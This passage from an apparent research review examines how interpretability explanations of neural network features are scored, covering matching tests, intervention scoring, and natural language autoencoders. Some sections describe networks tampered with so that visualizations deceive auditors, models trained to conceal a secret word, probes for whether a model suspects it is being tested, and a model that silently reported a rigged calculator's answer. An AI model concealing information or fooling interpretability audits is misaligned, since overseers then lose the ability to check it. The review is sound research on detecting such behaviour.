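A painted square may hide several things at once. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made more specific changes. They used an image-editing model to change one attribute of a bird without changing its pose or the background. For example, they changed a solid breast pattern to a spotted one. They also removed one kind of object, such as umbrellas, from photographs of everyday scenes. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

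Their matching score didn't involve raters. For each attribute, a program looked for up to three autoencoder features that, between them, were active on the photographs that people had labelled with that attribute. The score combines precision and recall:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This is stricter than most matching tests, because it counts false alarms across the whole collection of photographs.

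They then measured whether the matched features responded to the edits. For the attribute an edit adds, each pair of images scores +1 if the matched features switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 if nothing changes. Removed attributes are scored the same way, and the final score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. Suppose in 100 edits, the features for the added attribute switch on 40 times and off 5 times, for an average of 0.35. If the features for the removed attribute switch on 10 times and off 30 times, their average is −0.20, and the final score is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55.

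On the bird images, autoencoders with higher matching scores tended to respond better to the edits. On the everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero when the program could use up to three features for an object, and negative when it could use only one. TopK autoencoders matched the bird labels better as their dictionaries grew to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply.

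A feature can match a label because of something that often appears with the labelled object. If most umbrellas in a collection were on beaches, a feature for beaches would match the label "umbrella" fairly well, but it would stay active after an editor removed the umbrella. A larger dictionary gives the program more chances to find a match like this.

The correlations compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether the best-matched features within one autoencoder also respond best. The scoring also treats every feature as either on or off, so an edit that reduces a feature's activation from strong to weak counts as no response.

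### Scoring an explanation by its effects

Paulo and colleagues, who developed the detection and fuzzing tests, also proposed a test that changes the unit itself. In intervention scoring, a language model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A second language model then estimates how probable the explanation is, given each continuation. The score is the average of

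log P(explanation | changed text) − log P(explanation | normal text)

If the explanation is "reputation" and its probability rises from 0.2% after the normal text to 1% after the changed text, that pair contributes log 5, or about 1.6.

The change has to affect the model's output by the same amount for every feature. Otherwise, a researcher could amplify a feature until the model repeated a single word, which would make almost any feature's effect easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the amplification until it shifted the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

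In tests on Gemma 2 9B, real features had higher intervention scores than random directions, and correct explanations scored higher than explanations swapped between features. In one of the later layers, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose inputs were easier to describe tended to have effects that were slightly harder to describe.

But the fuzzing scores were for descriptions based on activating texts, while the intervention scores were for descriptions based on the tokens that amplification made more likely. The correlation therefore shows that a feature's fuzzing score does little to predict whether its effects have a simple description, but it doesn't show how well an input-based description predicts those effects.

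One feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. It is active wherever the next word is likely to concern reputation, and such passages may have little else in common. Raters would probably do badly on a matching test that asked which texts activate it, even though "promotes words about reputation" describes its effect well.

### Descriptions based on the output

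*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compares input-based and output-based descriptions on the same pair of tests. It produces output-based descriptions in two ways. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores, which gives a list of the words whose scores the feature raises most. The second amplifies the feature on 32 random texts and lists the words whose scores change most. A language model then summarizes the list.

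The input test is like Avrahamy and colleagues' writing test, but with only five texts of each kind. The description passes if the five texts written to fit it have a higher average activation than the other five. The output test is a kind of matching test. A language model judge sees three sets of text, one written with this feature amplified and two with random other features amplified, and has to pick the one for this feature. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

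The table shows pass rates for autoencoder features from two language models.

| Description based on | Llama 3.1 8B, input test | Llama 3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2, input test | GPT-2, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 56% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Words the direction favours | 20% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| Words changed by amplification | 25% | 53% | 25% | 43% |
| All three | 63% | 52% | 60% | 47% |

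In both models, the descriptions based on activating texts did far better than the output-based ones on the input test but about the same on the output test, so the size of the advantage on inputs did not predict the results on outputs. For one set of features from Gemma 2 2B, the output-based descriptions did clearly better on the output test, scoring 55 to 57% compared with 49%. Combining the sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

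The researchers also compared, by hand, descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features that had passed both tests. The input-based and output-based descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relationship for 13%. For the rest, the two descriptions covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, or the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one.

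People may find effects harder to judge than inputs. Six graduate students rated descriptions of another 100 features, and their ratings mostly matched the automated results. However, for descriptions based on the words a direction favours, they rated the effects slightly lower than expected. The researchers suggest that people struggle to notice a subtle change spread across many texts. When three students took the three-option output test, the language model judge outperformed them.

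### Similar photographs, different effects

Two features can be active on nearly the same parts of nearly the same photographs and still have different effects. Gu and colleagues show this by changing a feature inside an image network and using a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. Changing one feature affects whether a pattern is present, while changing another affects how dense it is. A matching test based on top photographs would contain almost the same questions for both features.

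They also gave these before-and-after pictures to the AI rater in their test with look-alike photographs. When the rater already had top and bottom images, adding the pictures raised its accuracy in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other. Any one of these gains could be chance, but because most settings improved, seeing a feature's effects seems to help a little in predicting which inputs activate it.

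### Putting the predictions back into the model

If explanations captured everything important about a layer's features, the model would work almost as well with feature activations predicted from the explanations alone in place of the real ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this substitution on Pythia 160M, a small language model, in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*.

Paulo and Belrose first replaced part of one layer with a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict that part's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Their transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. For each text, they had Llama 3 8B use every feature's explanation to predict how active that feature would be on the last token. They then put the predicted activations into the model and measured how much worse it became at predicting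 the next token.

When every activation was predicted from an explanation, the model performed about as badly as it did with the transcoder's output set to zero. It was about as good as a version of Pythia trained on only 10 to 15% of the data. Some of this drop in performance came from the transcoder itself, since adding it with the real activations already reduced performance to that of a version trained on about 25% of the data.

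False alarms were the main problem. Llama correctly identified inactive features only about 80% of the time, so it would have marked more than 6,500 features as active when only 32 were. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to match how often and how strongly each feature was really active, which removed many false alarms but also many correct predictions. Without rescaling, the model did much worse, as if it had barely been trained. When they rescaled using the exact distribution of predictions on the test texts, instead of an estimate from a limited sample, the model did better than with a zero output. They think a larger sample might achieve the same, but it was too expensive to try.

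As with a single rare feature, a rater can get a high matching score and still raise many false alarms. If a rater recognised 90% of the texts that activate each feature and raised false alarms on only 1% of the others, the expected score on two-option questions would be 94.5%. But on any one text, the rater would correctly identify about 29 of the 32 active features and wrongly add about 330 inactive ones.

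EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, found the same problem in Gemma 2 9B. A language model using the explanations correctly identified about 42% of active features and 90% of inactive ones. That would give about 66% on two-option questions. But in a dictionary of 131,000 features, the model would also wrongly mark about 13,000 as active on a text where only around 50 are. EleutherAI estimates that the model would need to identify at least 99.9% of inactive features correctly to produce coherent text. Even when the model was given the list of active features, its predictions of their strength had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the real values.

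Explanations with higher detection scores did lead to better predictions of both active and inactive features in both studies, so input-based scores contain useful information. In Gemma, keeping only the strongest active features, fewer than half of the total active, recovered much of the performance lost without the autoencoder's features. Explanations might therefore be good enough for the most important features if something else could eliminate the false alarms.

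A poor result on the substitution test doesn't show that any particular explanation is false. Small errors add up across thousands of features, and the language model making the predictions may misuse a good explanation. Fine-tuning this model for the task reduced false alarms but made it miss more active features.

Natural language autoencoders are a newer version of the idea. One language model describes a whole activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions still include false claims about the text the model was reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a case in which replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description, and steering the model to match, changed the end of a rhyming couplet about half the time.

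### Limits of interventional tests

Changing an image can produce an input unlike any the network normally receives. A painted square adds its own edges and shape, and the network may respond to those as well as to the loss of what the square covers. A square of fixed size also can't cover exactly the part that matters, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. Edited photographs look more natural, but the editing model may change something nobody notices.

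Changes to units can be just as crude. When researchers strongly amplified a Gemma 2 feature for buying things, the model produced long strings of "purchase purchase purchase". A judge could easily match this text to the feature's description, but it shows little about what the feature does in ordinary use. Too little amplification has no visible effect. In Gu and colleagues' study, changes to features for small parts of an image moved those features in the intended direction only 64% of the time, and one steering method ruined the picture at fairly low strengths.

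The effect of changing a feature can also depend on the surrounding text. The output test for descriptions uses general prompts such as "I think", but a feature that turns business competition into a "trade war" may show its usual effect only in text about business. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem by using prompts where the feature was naturally active.

Interventional tests also vary widely in how much computation they need. Listing the words that a feature's direction favours takes far less computation than searching a large collection of texts for its top examples. The output test needs 12 generated texts for each of the three sets, and its results are still noisy. For the substitution test on Pythia, Llama made about 327 million predictions to cover 10,000 short texts and one layer.

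Finally, several explanations may predict the same effect. In the output test, the two wrong sets of text come from random features, so a vague description such as "conflict" could be enough to pick out text about trade wars. Similarly, removing a dog from a photograph should lower the activation of the "pets" neuron from the beginning whether the explanation is "dog", "pet" or "animal". Replacing the dog with a cat would distinguish "dog" from the other two, and replacing it with a bear would distinguish "pet" from "animal".

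## Can an explanation be matched correctly and still be false?

A false explanation can easily be matched correctly, because it only has to fit the right option better than it fits the wrong ones. Someone looking for "the man with the red umbrella" at a station will probably find him even if the umbrella is orange.

### Finding a target and describing it

Consider a language model feature that responds to prices in dollars, and a question with four texts:

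- A. The repair came to $340, more than the car was worth.
- B. The ferry leaves from the north pier at high tide.
- C. She planted the beans along the south wall.
- D. The violinist tuned up behind the curtain.

Only text A activates the feature. The table shows what a rater would probably choose after reading each of four descriptions.

| Description | True of the feature? | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
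| Prices in dollars | Yes | A |
| People who have lost money | No | A |
| Prices in dollars, which the model uses to judge whether the writer is poor | Only the first part | A |
| Vegetable gardening | No | C |

The correct match rules out little besides vegetable gardening. A better foil could show that "people who have lost money" is false. If text C were "He lost his savings when the bank failed", a rater given that description would probably choose it.

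With the third description, a rater can find text A from the words "prices in dollars" alone, without using the false claim about judging the writer, so no foil can expose that claim. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld call the part that identifies the text the identifying clause and the rest the characterizing clause. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him without giving any evidence of what he did that night.

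Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when several incompatible answers fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a separate problem from sampling error, because better estimates of uncertainty don't solve it. The paper also points out that if at least one explanation fits perfectly, asking fewer kinds of question can increase the number of perfect fits but never reduce it. A matching test covers only a few inputs, so many candidate explanations remain consistent with its results.

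### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered image networks so that synthetic images of their units became completely misleading. In one example, they started with a unit for feathers and a unit for donuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. Their circuit passes on only the feather unit's activation for a photograph and only the donut unit's for a synthetic image. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but a synthetic image generated from it shows a donut.

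They did this to the whole last layer of Inception V1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier and relies instead on synthetic images usually activating a unit far more strongly than any photograph. The researchers added units that stay inactive at the levels photographs produce and dominate above them. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same synthetic image, with no change in accuracy.

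A matching test with photographs as the query examples would expose both tricks, since a picture of a donut doesn't help anyone choose the photographs of feathers. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that the second trick could also work on photographs. If the added units took over above the 95th percentile of ordinary activations, the top photographs would no longer show what the unit usually responds to. A test that took its reference and query examples from those photographs could then give a high score to an explanation that was wrong about the other 95% of activations.

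Doing this requires tampering with the network, perhaps to deceive an auditor, and Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that will ever be realistic. So they also examined an unaltered Inception V1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known category, such as cats. For each unit, they compared how the network processes the synthetic image with how it processes real photographs of that category. In the first two thirds of the layers, the network processed real cats about as differently from a synthetic cat as from pictures of airplanes or flowers.

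They conclude that synthetic images don't explain how networks process natural ones. That is fair if it refers to the route images take through the network, but a synthetic image could reach the cat unit by an unusual route and still correctly show what activates it.

They also proved a more general result about what anyone can learn from a unit's extremes. Suppose inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and a reader knows that a unit's activation is lowest, 0, at point 0.2 and highest, 1, at point 0.8. One such unit stays at 0 until point 0.5 and then climbs. Another starts climbing at point 0.2, reaches 1 at point 0.5 and stays there. The reader has the same information about both units, but at point 0.5 the first has an activation of 0 and the second an activation of 1. The safest guess for that point is 0.5, which is wrong by half the range for either unit.

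Any method of interpreting the extremes has a largest error at least this bad on some neural network unit. A second theorem gives a similar result for the easier task of saying whether an activation is closer to the highest or lowest value. The exceptions are very simple functions, such as a constant.

Yet Borowski and colleagues' participants scored 82% with synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues relate that task to their second theorem, because participants had to tell a strongly activating photograph from a weakly activating one. The score is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee that the reader will fail on some unit. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces such units. The participants also saw only photographs from the ends of the range, so they never had to judge the equivalent of point 0.5. They did even better when the explanations were photographs,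 and Geirhos and colleagues suggest this may be because synthetic images take different routes through the network.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Misleading scores may also appear in networks with random weights. Heap et al. trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder and use the descriptions in the fuzzing test. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

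In another version, each word received a new random code every time it appeared, and scores dropped almost to chance. Features seem able to score well as long as the network responds consistently to the same word, which even an untrained network does.

The random networks' features were simpler, though. Most of their activation fell on one or a few words, whereas the trained model's features covered a wider range of words in later layers. Descriptions of such simple features can be true, but their high scores aren't evidence that the model has learned anything. Claiming that they are would be what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what the researcher claims.

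The scores of trained and random models don't always overlap. The trained version had a clearer lead in smaller Pythia models, and in 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that scores separated trained from random one-layer networks well. Heap et al. also say that autoencoders may capture far more in trained models than in random ones, but they argue that the average score doesn't show it.

### Descriptions that repeat the input

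Some newer methods describe a model's whole activation at one point in a text, rather than a single unit. If such a description only restated the text, a rater could easily match it to the right one. The description might even be true, since activations contain information about the input, but the rater would learn nothing about the model that they couldn't learn by reading the text.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether this happens (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026). They define privileged information as information available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They used two methods in which a second language model, the verbalizer, answers questions about the first model's activations. LIT trains the verbalizer to do this, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into it without training. The questions were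 about simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the verbalizer the input text and the question, but no activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, access to the activations gave no advantage, although LIT beat the input-only version on some topics, such as athletes' sports for Llama (84% against 76%).

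Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary model using the reconstructed text answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for LIT. A verbalizer could therefore answer many of these questions by recovering the input and adding its own general knowledge. They also tested the verbalizer on facts that it knew and the target model didn't. The verbalizer often answered from its own knowledge, which made its answers false as accounts of the target model.

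Explanations of single units are less prone to this problem. Nobody can tell from a text alone which unit it activates, so even a plain description of a unit's inputs conveys something about the model.

### When a second model does the matching

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human rater with a language model. Anthropic's method, the natural language autoencoder, has two parts. The activation verbalizer is a copy of the model under study that takes in an activation where a word would normally go and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

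Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

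That is enough for these descriptions to do very well in a matching test with random foils. Let V be the average squared distance of activations from their mean. At a score of 0.7, the average squared distance from the reconstruction to the right activation is 0.3V. If the reconstructor makes the best possible use of the text, the average squared distance to a randomly chosen activation is about 1.7V (0.7V for the spread of the reconstructions plus V for the spread of the activations).

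Many claims in these explanations are still false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models but found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

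The same paper points out that the score doesn't always favor a more precise description. Suppose activations are single numbers and a vague description fits −2, −1, 1 and 2. The best reconstruction is their average, 0. A more precise description that fits only −1 and 1 has the same average, so it scores no higher on those two activations than the vague one.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

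Without preparation, the model copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts of the autoencoder on summaries of the preceding text, written by another Claude model. In a later experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one autoencoder started with ordinary summaries and another with summaries that Claude had tried to make entirely false. Claude also judged how many of the resulting claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

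| Starting summaries | Final reconstruction score | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

The reconstructor may have relied mostly on a few true details. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. Another autoencoder, trained only on the final paragraph of ordinary summaries, the part about the last word, reached 0.67. The false claims might also have varied systematically with the text, so the reconstructor could learn to use them as a code.

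A third version added the same sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence took up space without helping to tell one activation from another. Training therefore removes text that is useless for identification, whether or not it is true.

The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. Even the version with ordinary summaries produced far more false claims than Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages probably don't apply elsewhere.

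### A clause that nobody checks

Šekrst and Geld give an example of how a false claim could go unnoticed. A description might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first clause. If someone deleted the second, or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the edit changed the reconstruction.

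*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests single claims in a similar way, by reversing a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. A worse reconstruction shows that the reconstructor uses the claim's wording, but the paper notes that this can happen even when the claim is false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that the reconstructor responds to truth. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld think the second result undermines the first. They argue that if the score measured truth, deleting any false claim would affect it equally, so it must measure how close a claim is to the subject.

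This doesn't quite follow. Šekrst and Geld accept that faithfulness comes in degrees, and naming the wrong Korean king is less wrong than calling the text a recipe. A score that measured degrees of truth would produce the same order. Their stronger objection is that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment tested no claims about what the model was doing with it.

### Evidence that the descriptions are often right

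Claims about the theme of a text are more reliable than claims about details. For Opus 4.6, 64% of thematic claims fitted the text, 28% of claims about names and other entities did, and 24% of claims about details did. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and are wary of the details.

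They also checked for a hidden code in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Other evidence comes from editing descriptions, as in the rabbit-to-mouse experiment mentioned earlier. The description already mentioned a rabbit before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of the couplet. The researchers ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd.

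This could have happened only because the edit promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. The model had to give an odd number, but hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference between the two versions in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the setup was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

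Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the model's choice of number, but they don't accept that this makes it a belief about rewards. The model might respond to the edit as it would to a written instruction. In both experiments, the support comes from an interventional test (changing the model and watching what it does), not from the reconstruction score.

Independent methods have confirmed other findings. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that it had worked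 out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, partly answer the worry about restating the input. They used models that had learned to conceal a secret word, and described how each model's activations differed from those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. The secret word is privileged information in Li and colleagues' sense, and the researchers knew it in advance.

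Such answers are rarely available when they matter most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested, but no one can look up what the model really suspected. Their measure rose when they steered the model towards that suspicion, and tended to fall when they made the test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out, however, that an activation that merely tracked artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way.

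### Controls for a matching test

To claim that high matching scores reflect something a network has learned, researchers should also use the same method to explain a copy with random weights, and give raters the same kind of questions. Only the difference between the scores can count as evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the real result with many random copies. If the real network scores higher than all 20 of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

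The paper describes such controls as easy to run, which is true for automated tests. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 2,520 answers per network from people, so testing 20 random copies the same way would require about 50,000 more. Researchers could instead test one random copy with people and the rest with a language model. They could also randomize only part of the network, or use a partly trained version, to find out where the advantage comes from. These controls are unnecessary if the claim is only that people find the explanations understandable.

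The random copy doesn't show whether an explanation is true, so the test also needs deliberately false explanations. Explanations swapped between units are usually too easy to reject. A more demanding set would keep the identifying clause and change the rest. For the dollar feature, one group of raters could see only "prices in dollars". A second could also read that the model uses prices to judge whether the writer is poor, and a third that it uses them to choose a polite tone. If all three groups score about the same, their scores support only the shared clause, "prices in dollars". Other false explanations should change the identifying clause, as "people who have lost money" does. The Bayesian calculation earlier in the report requires the share of these that pass.

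The third control gives people only the model's input. For a description of a whole activation, someone who has seen only the text writes a rival description, and raters try to match both. If raters match both equally well, the matching score is no evidence that the real description contains anything beyond the text. This control detects descriptions that restate the text in different words, which an adjustment for leakage based on shared words would miss. For a single unit, an ordinary control condition serves the same purpose.

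A characterizing clause can pass all three controls even if no one has tested it. Šekrst and Geld suggest a further step for natural language autoencoders, based on the rhyme experiment. A researcher edits the clause and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the clause, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If it does change, the researcher adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the edited clause implies.
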